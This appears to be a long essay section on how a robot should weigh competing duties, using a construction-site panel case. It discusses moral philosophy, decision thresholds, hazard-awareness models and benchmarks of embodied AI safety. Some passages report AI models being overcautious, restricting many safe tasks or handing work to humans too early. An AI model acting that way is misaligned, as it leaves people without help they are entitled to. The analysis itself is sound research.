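The employer owes care to the fitter too, and many people think that not injuring the fitter comes first. Hutler and colleagues call this the principle of nonmaleficence, or "do no harm". Under this principle, an agent must avoid directly causing harm within its area of responsibility, which takes priority over preventing harm. On their account, nobody may harm one person even to protect many others, for example by killing one to save five. They treat the principle as a minimum standard for robots in healthcare.

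The panel robot would cause harm if it let go and the panel hit the fitter, but would only allow harm if it held on and the second worker fell. Under nonmaleficence, the robot should therefore hold on and shout.

James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with two invented cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Jones seems as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is about how much justification an act needs. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter your home without permission, but a police break-in with no justification is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Smith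 and Jones have no justification, so comparing them can't show whether killing needs a stronger one than letting die. The panel robot has a serious reason for each of its choices, so Quinn's point applies directly to its case.

A better reply accepts the distinction but denies that letting go would cause the fitter's injury, because the robot would only stop holding up the panel, not push it. Philosophers disagree about cases like this, in which someone removes a barrier to harm. Quinn counts them all as doing harm, Philippa Foot's followers count them as allowing it, and others put them in a third category.

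Jeff McMahan offers the most useful test here. In his view, someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection themselves and it either needs their continuing effort or has not yet started to work. So a man causes harm if he pulls away a self-standing net that a firefighter has placed under his falling enemy, because he did not provide the net and it needed nothing more from anyone. The panel robot provides the support itself and has to keep providing it, so by McMahan's test, letting go would merely allow the fitter's injury. The robot would then be choosing between two ways of allowing harm, and nonmaleficence would no longer favour the fitter.

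This is the strongest reply, but it overlooks how the fitter came to be in danger. A doctor who unplugs a patient from a respirator returns the patient to a danger that already existed. But the panel was no danger to the fitter until somebody raised it, and the fitter is standing under it because the robot took the weight. Samuel Rickless usually counts removing a barrier as allowing harm, but he makes an exception for a man standing on a gallows with a noose round his neck. Opening the trap door starts the harm, because nothing was killing the man before then. Hutler and colleagues also say that a robot can directly cause harm by failing to complete a task it has taken on, as when a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient.

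A case from Nathan Hanna supports giving priority to the fitter. A woman has put poison in a teapot, and one person will soon drink from it. She can warn that person or save five strangers from drowning, but not both. Hanna thinks that intuitively she must give the warning, because she is responsible for that danger. The robot likewise helped endanger the fitter but had nothing to do with the pit. The comparison is imperfect because raising a panel, unlike poisoning tea, is innocent, but in both cases someone owes extra care to the person they have endangered.

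Frances Kamm separates reasons for the rule against harming that depend on the agent's own point of view from reasons that depend on the victim's status. The first kind may not apply to a machine that has no experiences, but the second kind arguably does. Quinn gives a reason of the second kind when he argues that if others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. The fitter has the same complaint whether a person or a robot drops the panel.

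But the rule should probably not be absolute. If the panel would bruise the fitter's shoulder and the fall would kill the second worker, the robot should let go, even though strict nonmaleficence seems to forbid it. If both injuries would be equally serious, it should hold on. Kamm says that a bystander must not divert a trolley from a track with five people on it to another track with five people on it, and the numbers are equal here too, with one person under the panel and one at the pit. For the cases in between, none of these philosophers specifies how much worse the injury from the fall must be than the injury from the panel, so a designer has to decide.

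### Asimov's inaction clause

The inaction clause in Asimov's First Law, from his 1942 story "Runaround", is an early statement of a robot's duty to protect. Hutler and colleagues say that the law blurs the difference between the duty not to harm (nonmaleficence) and the duty to give aid (beneficence). The two duties rank equally, and both come before obedience, which is the Second Law.

If a robot took the clause literally, it would hardly get any work done. On a building site, someone is always up a ladder or lifting something badly, and the clause sets no minimum for how serious, likely or close the danger has to be. Any of these risks would take priority over the fitter's instruction to "hold it". Asimov later extended the duty with a law that forbids a robot to let humanity as a whole come to harm. Singer's principle is similarly demanding because it ignores distance, and he accepts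 that we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. He allows for people becoming less effective through overwork, but this wouldn't limit a robot's duty because robots don't get tired.

In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers have to work briefly near dangerous radiation, and their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The manufacturer therefore supplies some robots without the clause that forbids them to let people come to harm through inaction. Susan Calvin, the story's robot psychologist, points out that one of these robots could release a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to catch it. The shortened law would not forbid this, because the harm would come from the weight's fall and not from the robot's own action. A designer who deletes the clause would therefore make both the fitter and the second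 worker less safe.

The alternative is to keep the duty but limit it, for example by proximity, role, severity and imminence. Singer denies that distance matters in itself, but accepts that we may be better able to judge what people near us need, and to help them. That is a good enough reason to have the robot attend to people nearby. Scheutz and Arnold say that designers should also consider what people expect of an agent close to someone in need. A fixed radius would be a crude limit, though, because what the robot can do in time matters more than distance. A robot connected to every camera on the site could see dozens of people in danger and reach only one or two.

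A robot's role is easier to write down. Hutler and colleagues say a robot's "sphere of responsibility" depends on its task, its design and its surroundings. But a designer could define the panel robot's role so narrowly that the robot would ignore the pit. Scheutz and Arnold allow a companion robot to set aside its role to save a life on the subway track, and that seems right. Whether a robot responds when someone is about to die should not depend on its role, though its role can decide whether it should deal with a loose cable or leave it to somebody else.

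Scanlon's principle and the weak version of Singer's apply only to something very bad, which excludes most everyday risks on a site. To judge how bad a danger is, a robot has to know about the person as well as the object. Hutler and colleagues are developing what they call a harm ontology, which links the features of objects to the vulnerabilities of particular people. For example, a supermarket cleaning robot that bumps into someone may only annoy them, but it may cause a serious injury if it knocks away an elderly person's cane.

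The requirement that danger be imminent does the most to limit how often the robot must leave its work. If a pit will be open all week, the robot can report it to a supervisor and keep working. It needs to step in itself only when someone is seconds from the edge and there is no time to tell anyone else.

With these limits, the robot would rarely have to leave a task on a well-run site, but on a badly run one it might encounter a serious and imminent danger every hour. Scanlon's allowance for past sacrifices doesn't solve this problem, because the coworker is the one losing time, and no amount of lost time makes the next person's life matter less. When dangers are that frequent, the employer should stop work and make the site safe.

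### What the duty asks of designers

Scheutz and Arnold's paper in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* is one of the few works that consider a robot leaving a task without being told to. In the example most like the panel case, a robot is repairing a road with a jackhammer when a child runs after a ball into the path of a car that can't stop in time. The robot could put itself in front of the car. This case is easier than the panel case because nobody is depending on the jackhammer. The paper is theoretical, and Scheutz and Arnold did not build or test a robot.

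They suggest that designers write each norm in this form:

C ⇒ {¬}{O, P}{α, σ}

C is a context, such as "a person is standing under the load". The context implies that an action α (such as gripping the panel) or a state of affairs σ (such as the panel being supported) is obligatory (O) or permitted (P). The negation sign ¬ means that it isn't. A robot can often bring about the same state through different actions.

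In the fitter's case, the choice between α and σ determines when the robot may let go of the panel. If the norm requires the robot to grip the panel, letting go violates the norm even when a trestle is taking the weight. If the norm requires only that something supports the panel, the robot may leave once a trestle is supporting it. The second version protects the fitter just as well and gives the robot more ways to help the second worker.

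Scheutz and Arnold want designers to build robots that do good as well as avoid doing wrong, and that don't stand by in an emergency. They cite the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who asked what decent person would ignore a child at the edge of a well. They also want the robot's reasoning to be explicit, so that people can hold someone accountable for it. They leave the questions of which norms a robot should have and how to order them to wider policy discussion.

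Scheutz and Arnold also ask how a robot should move from its ordinary job to an emergency and back, and whether people nearby will be able to tell which it is doing. Science News Explores gives an example of returning to the ordinary job. A robot walking a dog drops the leash to save a person. Afterward, it should be able to explain why it came home without the dog, and it should go and look for it. Similarly, the panel robot would still owe the fitter help after leaving, starting with a check that they were unhurt. Scheutz and Arnold add that a robot may need to discourage people from copying it. Someone who followed the robot onto the subway track could be killed by the train.

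## How sure the robot must be before it acts

The robot's duty to protect the second worker depends on whether that worker is in danger, which the robot can only estimate. If it waits until it is certain, the worker may already have fallen, but if it leaves at every hint of danger, the fitter can't trust it to hold anything. A designer therefore has to decide how probable the danger must be before the robot warns, and how probable before it leaves.

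### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the second worker will fall if the robot carries on. Suppose the designer compares three options using the illustrative values below.

| Option | If the danger is real | If it is a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 0 | 0 |
| Warn | 60 | −1 |
| Leave | 100 | −20 |

Every value is relative to carrying on, so the first row contains only zeros. When there is danger, warning gains less than leaving because the second worker may not hear the shout or may react too slowly. When there is no danger, a shout causes a moment's irritation, while leaving interrupts the work and may bruise the fitter.

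To get the expected value of an option, the designer multiplies its two values by p and 1 − p and adds the results:

- Warn: 60p − (1 − p) = 61p − 1
- Leave: 100p − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 20

Warning is better than silence when 61p − 1 > 0, so the first threshold is p = 1/61, or about 1.6%. Leaving is better than warning when 120p − 20 > 61p − 1. This simplifies to 59p > 19, so the second threshold is p = 19/59, or about 32%.

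A designer who overlooked the option of shouting a warning would set the second threshold too low. Leaving is better than carrying on once p passes 1/6 (about 17%), but between 17% and 32%, staying put and shouting is better than either.

When p is below 1.6%, the robot carries on. From 1.6% to 32%, it warns and keeps hold of the panel, and above 32% it leaves. At p = 10%, for example, warning is worth 5.1 and leaving is worth −8. At p = 50%, warning is worth 29.5 and leaving is worth 40.

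With more time, the robot could have an option between just shouting and letting go of the panel. Suppose it has ten seconds and can shout while lowering the panel onto a trestle, which gains 80 if the danger is real and loses 6 if it isn't. The robot should then just shout if the probability of danger is below 20%, shout and lower the panel if it is between 20% and 41%, and let go at once if it is above 41%. Having a safe way to put the panel down therefore raises the probability of danger at which the robot should drop it.

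### How far the answer depends on the values

In the panel case, a dropped panel harms the fitter just as much whether or not the danger was real. The values for leaving already include this harm if a successful rescue is worth 120 and the harm to the fitter is 20. Leaving is then worth 120 − 20 = 100 when the danger is real and −20 when it isn't. With the two values separated, the designer can change the harm to the fitter without changing the value of the rescue.

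| Change to the values | Warn above | Leave above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6% | 32% |
| Harm to the fitter is 2 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Harm to the fitter is 5 | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| Harm to the fitter is 40 | 1.6% | 66% |
| Harm to the fitter is 60 or more | 1.6% | Never |
| A warning gains 20 if the danger is real | 4.8% | 19% |
| A warning gains 90 if the danger is real | 1.1% | 66% |
| A false warning costs 5 | 7.7% | 27% |

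How sure the robot must be before it leaves depends heavily on how much its leaving would harm the fitter. If the panel is already on a trestle, that harm is close to zero, and the robot should leave almost as readily as it shouts. If a falling panel would do half as much harm as the rescue would do good, the robot should never let go, however sure it is about the pit, because shouting already achieves about half of the good without hurting anyone.

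The calculation also treats an injury that the robot causes as no worse than an equal injury that it fails to prevent. A designer who considers harm caused by the robot worse should assign the fitter's injury a higher value. Doubling that value from 20 to 40 raises the threshold for leaving from 32% to 66%.

The threshold for warning stays low throughout, and the illustrative values probably set it too high. Under those values, preventing a fall with a shout is worth only 60 needless shouts. A designer who would accept a thousand needless shouts to prevent one fall should have the robot warn at about 0.1%. One low threshold for warning would therefore suit most sites, but the threshold for leaving has to depend on what the robot is holding and who is underneath it.

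### Why most alarms are false

The chance that a detector's alarm is correct depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common the danger is, which statisticians call the base rate. If the danger is rare, even a detector that is right 95% of the time may not be reliable enough to act on.

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 approaches to the pit is dangerous. In the rest, the person turns away or stops in time. The detector raises an alarm for 95% of the dangerous approaches and for 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 approaches:

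- 100 are dangerous, and the detector raises an alarm for 95 of them
- 99,900 are harmless, and the detector raises an alarm for 999 of them

That makes 1,094 alarms, of which 95 (8.7%) are real. An 8.7% chance of danger is well above the threshold for warning and well below the original threshold for leaving, so the robot should warn and stay. Leaving would have an expected value of about −9.6, against 4.3 for a warning.

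The same alarm calls for a different response where danger is more or less common:

| Share of approaches that are dangerous | Chance that an alarm is real | Best response with the original values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | Leave |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | Warn and stay |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | Carry on |

A designer can't choose a sensible response for the robot from the detector's accuracy alone. A robot that behaves well beside an open pit on a crowded site might abandon its work far too often on a quiet, well-fenced site.

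Catching more of the dangerous approaches barely raises the chance that an alarm is real. If the detector caught all of them instead of 95%, that chance would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.2% would instead raise it to 32%. A better catch rate still matters, because the detector misses 5 of the 100 dangerous approaches and the robot gives no warning of those.

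The advice to warn and stay also depends on the values used. If the harm to the fitter were less than about 6, the robot should leave at 8.7%. If the harm from a false warning were more than about 5.7, perhaps because people no longer believed a robot that shouted constantly, it should say nothing. This second case is a real possibility, because there would be more than ten false alarms for every real one.

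### Whether the person knows about the danger

Most of the uncertainty in p is about the second worker's intentions. The robot can get a map of the pit from the site and follow the worker's path with its cameras, but neither shows whether the worker, like the trained rigger, intends to stop at the edge.

Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, propose a way for a robot to estimate what a person knows. Their danger-awareness coefficient, β, is either 1 or 0. It is 1 for someone who is aware of the danger and acts to reduce it. It is 0 for someone who hasn't noticed the danger, is careless, or assumes that the robot will keep clear. The main example is a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car. In the model, the pedestrian chooses the action with the lowest total cost:

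total cost = goal cost + β × safety cost

The goal cost falls as the pedestrian gets closer to the far pavement, and the safety cost rises as the car gets closer to the pedestrian. If β is 0, the safety term disappears and the pedestrian keeps walking.

The car starts with a 50% probability that the pedestrian is aware. After every step, it updates that probability using Bayes' rule, comparing how likely the observed action would be under each value of β. The pedestrian can stop, or walk or run in either direction, which makes five possible actions. The model assumes that people choose at random 10% of the time, so every action has at least a 2% chance.

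Suppose the car is close enough that a pedestrian who is aware of it would turn back. With these settings, an unaware pedestrian has a 92% chance of walking on, and an aware one has a 2% chance. If the pedestrian walks on, the car's estimate of the probability that they are aware drops from 50% to about 2% in a single step. When the car is far away, both kinds of pedestrian would walk on, so watching them doesn't change the estimate. Real people are less predictable, so a real robot should update its estimate more slowly.

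Because watching may reveal so little, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues argue that a robot should also signal and watch for a reaction, as a driver does when sounding the horn at a pedestrian. Their simulated car flashes its high beams when a 10% limit on the probability of a collision starts to restrict its planning. In one simulation, a pedestrian who had not noticed the car ran back to the pavement after the signal, and the car continued without stopping. When the pedestrian took no notice of the signal, the car stopped.

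For the panel robot, a shout would likewise be both a warning and a test. Suppose the robot shouts after an alarm that is real 8.7% of the time, and the second worker doesn't react. If people who are about to fall are five times as likely as people who are safe to fail to react (for example, 40% compared with 8%), this would raise p to 32%. The missing reaction also suggests that a second shout would achieve less than the first, so the robot should be willing to leave at a lower probability than before. But waiting one second for a reaction uses a quarter of the available time, and a rigger concentrating on a load might not react to a shout either.

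In this research, however, the robot itself is the hazard. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues define danger as a likely collision between the person and the robot, so a car that classifies a pedestrian as unaware can end the danger by stopping. If the classification is wrong, the car has stopped needlessly, but a panel robot that makes the same mistake may drop a panel on the fitter when it had no need to act.

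The coefficient β also doesn't distinguish someone who hasn't noticed the danger from someone who has noticed and doesn't care. A car has to avoid hitting either of them. But a rescuer might reasonably treat them differently, because a competent adult may choose to take a risk, so the panel robot would need a measure that distinguishes the two.

In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) moved the method from simulation to a real wheeled robot, which tracked a person's legs with a laser scanner. They also accounted for people predicting what the robot will do next. The robot could distinguish a person who helped to avoid a collision from one who didn't, and it deviated 62% more from its shortest path, by the paper's index, when the person didn't help. This is evidence that a robot can infer something about awareness from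 movement, but the only danger was again a collision with the robot, and the robot only had to take a detour when a person was unaware. The method also needs a lot of computation, which grows as the robot predicts further ahead.

### Whether current systems can act in time

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the robot's estimate arrives after the person has fallen. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built ProAgent, a system that watches a scene and decides for itself when to step in. One situation it is meant for is a worker approaching a hazardous area.

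ProAgent's designer gives it a standing role, permissions and operating limits, rather than a specific task. At each moment it receives what its sensors detect, who is present, which devices it can use and how its earlier actions turned out. It then either stays silent or responds with one or more messages to people or actions by devices.

This formulation suits the panel case quite well. The robot's role could include watching for falls, and its permissions could let it shout at any time but let go of a load only once it is secured. It could also shout and move at the same time. Yang and colleagues stress that recognising a need is different from having permission to act on it. In one of their recordings, a person slumps back onto a sofa, and the robot approaches and stays nearby. They say that checking on someone may be reasonable before the cause is known, but that escalating needs more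 evidence and authority. This is also a graded response, though they describe it only in words and derive no thresholds.

ProAgent uses a small AI model to decide repeatedly whether to respond, and a larger one to work out what to say or do. In tests on recorded video, the small model made about 4.7 decisions per second, which would allow about 19 in the four seconds of the panel case.

Yang and colleagues ran those tests on 200 videos, giving the system either a specific question, such as what the white car was doing, or only a role, such as helping a driver understand the traffic. They scored timing with F1, a measure that falls when a system responds outside the marked periods or fails to respond within them. ProAgent scored 42.4% with a question, against 36.2% for the best rival system, and 33.5% with only a role, against 32.0% for the best rival. It still mistimed or missed many responses,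 and it did worse when, like the panel robot, it hadn't been told what to look for.

However, it made few false triggers, with 0.04 per minute with a question and 0.18 with a role. The rival with the closest score in the role condition made 7.65 per minute. Even so, 0.18 per minute is about 11 an hour. A building site could perhaps tolerate that many needless shouts, but not a robot that let go of its load that often. Some of these triggers may have been useful responses that the reference answers didn't include. A low count can also be misleading. Another rival, Dispider, made only 0.05 false triggers per minute but had an F1 of 1.1%.

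F1 gives equal weight to a missed response and a false trigger. In the illustrative values, however, failing to warn someone in real danger loses 60, while a false warning loses 1. The system with the best F1 may therefore not be the best choice for a site.

Yang and colleagues also tested five systems with Reachy Mini, a small robot, in 60 cases, 20 of which called for a warning about an emerging error or risk. The timing error is the average gap between when a warning was due and when the system began to respond. The completion score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the required response took place.

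| System | Timing error on warnings | Completion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProAgent | 1.26 seconds | 0.893 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.62 seconds | 0.827 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 2.35 seconds | 0.719 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.08 seconds | 0.712 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.39 seconds | 0.326 |

If the robot in the panel case responded late by ProAgent's average error, the second worker would have about 2.7 seconds to hear the warning, understand it and stop. That might be enough for a warning, but it is very little time for the robot to put down the panel and cross to the pit. If the robot were late by GPT-6 Astra's average error, it would start to respond just after the worker fell.

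The averages don't distinguish early responses from late ones, though. An error of 1.26 seconds does almost no harm if a warning is early but could be fatal if it is late. Leaving early is more dangerous than warning early, because the fitter may be hurt before the robot can see that the second worker is safe. In a separate test on 250 questions about recorded video, ProAgent's timing model responded too early 71 times, too late 10 times and not at all 26 times. Similar errors on a building site would matter much less for a warning than for letting go.

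Slow responses may be a bigger problem for the general-purpose models than poor judgement. In that separate test, which had no real-time deadline, GPT-6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5 responded at the right point in 72% to 80% of cases, compared with 57% for ProAgent's timing model. But in the live video tests, the three commercial models averaged 14.6 to 19.8 seconds to produce their first words, including network delays, while ProAgent took about 1.1 seconds. A model running on a distant server could help a robot plan its work around a pit, but on these figures it would be too slow to shout a warning.

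### Too much caution and too little

A robot that notices a danger in time can still choose the wrong response. Cui and colleagues tested that choice with EmbodiSafety, which has 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of two to eight images. They took the images from AI-generated video, because real accidents rarely appear in robot recordings and staging them would be unsafe.

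A model passes a task only if it gets the response, the hazard and the handling right. To check the answer key, three experts labelled 320 of the tasks without seeing the key. Their majority choice matched it in 94.0% of the single-image tasks and 91.7% of the sequences.

Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best overall score, was much more likely to be too cautious than too bold. It restricted 49% of the single-image tasks that were safe to carry out, but went ahead without a necessary precaution in only 5% of those that needed one. For sequences, the figures were 42% and 3%. Several smaller models were more often too bold than too cautious. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, simply went ahead in 88% of the sequences that called for a precaution, a refusal, a question or human help.

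In most of these tasks, being cautious means doing less, asking first or calling a person. A threshold that restricts many safe tasks in order to miss few dangerous ones can be sensible if the extra caution causes only a short delay. In the panel case, it is not clear which action is cautious. Doing less means holding the panel while the second worker walks on, and a supervisor who is two minutes away cannot help within four seconds.

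Training can make overcaution worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 40,000 safety examples. The share of tasks it passed rose from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences. But in sequences where the robot could have safely corrected a failure itself, the share it handed to a human too early rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. The trained model never attempted its own correction when a human was needed, so it had replaced one kind of error with another. It also restricted 71.9% of the safe sequences, up from 47.4%. The model seems to have become more easily triggered into caution, as well as better at telling situations apart.

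An earlier test, *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found a similar trade-off. AI models carried out household tasks step by step in a simulator, in 161 scenarios containing 388 hazards. *IS-Bench* checked whether the model dealt with each hazard at the right moment, for example by wiping a dirty plate before putting food on it. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its tasks but only 33.8% safely.

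The researchers then told the models to identify possible risks before planning. Lu and colleagues report that this raised the share of hazards the models handled by an average of 9.3 percentage points and lowered task success by 9.4, though the scores they list for all 16 models imply a fall in success nearer 12 points. The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro safely completed 52.5% of tasks, up from 42.5%, and lost little overall success. GPT-4o's overall success fell to 53.8%, with no change in the share of tasks it completed safely.

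GPT-4o handled 91% of hazards when the researchers told it exactly which ones to deal with, compared with 62% after a general reminder. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is noticing hazards. They tested older models, and newer results point to a second difficulty, which is choosing an adequate response. In EmbodiSafety sequences that called for extra precautions, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed an inadequate response in 20% of the cases where it had identified the hazard and chosen the right type of response, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 27%. Similarly, a robot holding a panel could recognise that the second worker is about to fall and still choose a poor way to put the panel down.

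The wording of the instruction also helps the models a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 50.3% of the single-image EmbodiSafety tasks with all the information, and 32.3% when it saw only the instruction. "Hold it" gives no hint of a pit, so the panel robot has to find the danger entirely by looking. The order of events matters too, because one image can't show that someone is walking backwards. On image sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 57.4% to 44.4% when the researchers shuffled the earlier images. The scores of the four weaker models in the same comparison hardly changed, which suggests that they made little use of the order.

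### A coworker who objects

The models in these tests choose a response without having to estimate p. To apply the thresholds for warning and leaving, a designer would first have to find out how often each type of alarm turned out to be real on a particular site. The test conditions are also quite different from those on a building site. EmbodiSafety uses generated images, and the model's choices don't change what happens next. In IS-Bench, the scene changes only through the robot's own actions, so the tests don't include people walking towards a hazard.

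For the panel case, the most important omission from these tests is a coworker who objects. ProAgent's robot tests cover guidance, warnings and social interaction, but they aren't designed around a person who depends on the robot's current task and wants it to stay. In EmbodiSafety and IS-Bench, the robot has a task to complete, but no coworker protests when it stops.

An objection could change the decision in two ways. Suppose the robot shouts a warning and the fitter shouts back, "Don't let go!" The fitter may have looked round and seen that the second worker has stopped, which should lower the robot's estimate of p. Or the fitter may not have looked and may be warning the robot that the panel is about to crush them. This gives the robot no information about the pit, but it should raise the robot's estimate of the harm in leaving. Both are reasons to keep holding the panel, but only the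 first is a reason to stop warning the second worker. If there is time, the robot could ask the fitter which they mean. A useful test would present the same scene with each kind of objection and check whether the system kept warning the second worker when it should.

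## Three ways to rank competing duties

Even with exact injury probabilities, a robot needs a way to decide which duty takes priority. The panel robot should protect the second worker, avoid hurting the fitter and do as the fitter says, but it can't do all three. Researchers have built three kinds of mechanism for such conflicts. One puts the duties in a fixed order, another gives each duty a weight, and a third simulates each possible action and scores the result. The tests used small robots and computer simulations, and none included a coworker who depended on the robot's grip.

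### A fixed order

Asimov's laws are the best-known fixed order. Protecting people comes before obeying them, and obeying them comes before the robot's own survival.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, turned a fixed order into a procedure that a computer can run. The designer supplies a priority list, such as humans first and robots second, and a severity number for each bad outcome. The robot predicts the outcomes of every available action and then filters the actions:

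1. For each action, it adds up the severity of everything that would happen to those at the top of the list.
2. It keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
3. It repeats this for the next entry on the list, using only the actions that are left.

If several actions remain at the end, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tested Asimov's order on real robots. They used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, and one of them stood in for a human. The arena had two marked locations, and the researchers designated one as dangerous. They ran four experiments:

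- With no order and nobody else at risk, the robot abandoned a goal in the dangerous location and went to the safe one.
- When the stand-in ordered it to the dangerous location, it went.
- When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot left its own route to block the way, although this took it closer to the danger than the stand-in.
- When the stand-in gave an order and then walked towards danger, the robot put off the order, stopped the stand-in and then carried out the order.

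The last experiment is one of the few real tests of a robot setting aside an instruction in order to rescue someone. But the stand-in both gave the order and was the person at risk, so protecting one person never meant hurting another. The robot could also move more than twice as fast as the stand-in.

A fixed order works well in the panel case until the fitter is also in serious danger. Suppose the designer ranks human safety first and obedience second, and gives a fall into the pit a severity of 10.

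| If the robot lets go | Human total if it holds on | Human total if it lets go | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The panel rests on a trestle | 10 | 0 | It goes to the second worker |
| The panel bruises the fitter (2) | 10 | 2 | It goes to the second worker |
| The panel crushes the fitter (10) | 10 | 10 | A tie, so it obeys and holds on |

In the last row, human safety doesn't settle the choice, so the next entry on the list determines it. The robot holds on only because the fitter said "hold it" before either of them knew about the second worker. Holding on may well be right, but that instruction is a poor reason for it.

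The designer could avoid ties by ranking one person above the other. But a robot that ranked the fitter first would let the second worker die to save the fitter from a bruise, and one that ranked the second worker first would crush the fitter to prevent a sprained ankle.

Small risks cause a different problem. Dennis and colleagues give each action a definite set of predicted outcomes, so a shout that works 60% of the time has to count as either working or failing. A designer could multiply each severity by its probability, but then a passer-by with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious fall (severity 10) would add 0.001 to the total for staying. If the panel were on a trestle, so that the total for leaving was 0, the robot would leave the fitter to follow the passer-by around the site.

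The usual remedy is to set a minimum level of danger before the duty to protect takes priority. Vanderelst and Winfield scored the stand-in's safety from 0 to 1, according to how far from the dangerous spot it would end up. The robot took orders into account only when that score was above 0.75, which with their settings meant a distance of about 36 centimetres. The threshold stops trivial risks from overriding every task, but a centimetre's difference in the robot's prediction can decide whether it considers the fitter's instruction at all.

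A fixed order is the easiest of the three to check. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a program that tests whether a statement is true in every possible run of a piece of software. They gave their procedure four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes (the human or the robot could fall into a hole or be in a collision), which makes 65,536 cases. The model checker proved that the procedure would select an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action would have done so too.

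The proof covers only the choice among predicted outcomes, so a robot can choose correctly and still fail to save people. The same researchers tested the procedure in a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid, with two simulated humans who might walk into a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that neither human fell in if the robot knew of the danger and had a clear path to them. But one of the humans still fell into the hole 71.9% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, nearer its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way. The procedure looked only one action ahead, so it couldn't detect that a seemingly harmless first move would make a later rescue impossible.

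### Weighted norms

A designer who finds a fixed order too rigid can give each norm a number for its importance. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) developed such a method in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* and tried it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot.

In this method, a norm conflict is a situation in which two things are each obligatory but can't both happen. For the panel robot, these are keeping the fitter unhurt and keeping the second worker unhurt. In standard logics of obligation, such a conflict makes everything obligatory, an absurd result called normative explosion. The method avoids this by letting the robot temporarily suspend a norm in exchange for a penalty.

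Each norm is a sentence in linear temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every future step", U means "until" and ¬ means "not". The vacuum robot has four norms:

| Norm | In temporal logic | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every room clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't interrupt people who are speaking | ¬talk U ¬talking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
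| Don't injure humans or allow them to be injured | G ¬injured, for every human | 40,000 |

The robot's world is a Markov decision process, which means a list of possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. At every time step, the robot chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Keeping a norm is free, and suspending it costs its weight. The total is the violation cost:

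violation cost = Σ γᵗ × (the weights of all norms suspended at step t)

Here Σ means the sum over all time steps, starting from t = 0. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a violation counts for 1% less with each step into the future. This keeps the total finite when a norm stays suspended forever. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected violation cost.

In the main example, one room has broken glass on the floor, and a human is in the other. At each step, the human has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms, and they will be injured if they enter the room with the glass. The robot can't warn anyone, and vacuuming the glass will damage the robot.

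- Ignoring the glass for one step leaves the room dirty and risks an injury, which costs 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Ignoring it for longer costs more.
- Vacuuming it at once damages the robot, which costs 200.

So the robot vacuums up the glass. This result doesn't depend much on the exact weights. The weight for injuring a human could drop from 40,000 to about 1,600 before ignoring the glass for a single step ranked equally with vacuuming.

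Kasenberg and Scheutz then let the robot warn the human, who may be on the phone. Reaching the human takes one step, and there is an 80% chance that the call will still be going on. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass where it is forever adds a penalty of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 under the cleaning norm. The total is 103.96, which is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass.

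This second result is much more sensitive to the settings. If the weight for clean rooms were 2 instead of 1, the total for leaving the glass would be 203.96 and the robot would vacuum it up. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.995 has almost the same effect, with a total of 203.98. So the robot's choice between damaging itself and leaving broken glass on someone's floor can depend on γ, whose main purpose is to keep a sum finite. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

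To apply the method to the panel, suppose the second worker will certainly fall if the robot does nothing, and a shout reduces the chance to 40%. Letting go will certainly save the second worker but has a 50% chance of injuring the fitter. Obeying the fitter has a weight of 1, and shouting costs 5. Counting each injury once and ignoring the discount over a few seconds, the costs are:

- Hold on silently: 40,000
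- Hold on and shout: 40,000 × 0.4 + 5 = 16,005
- Let go: 40,000 × 0.5 + 1 = 20,001

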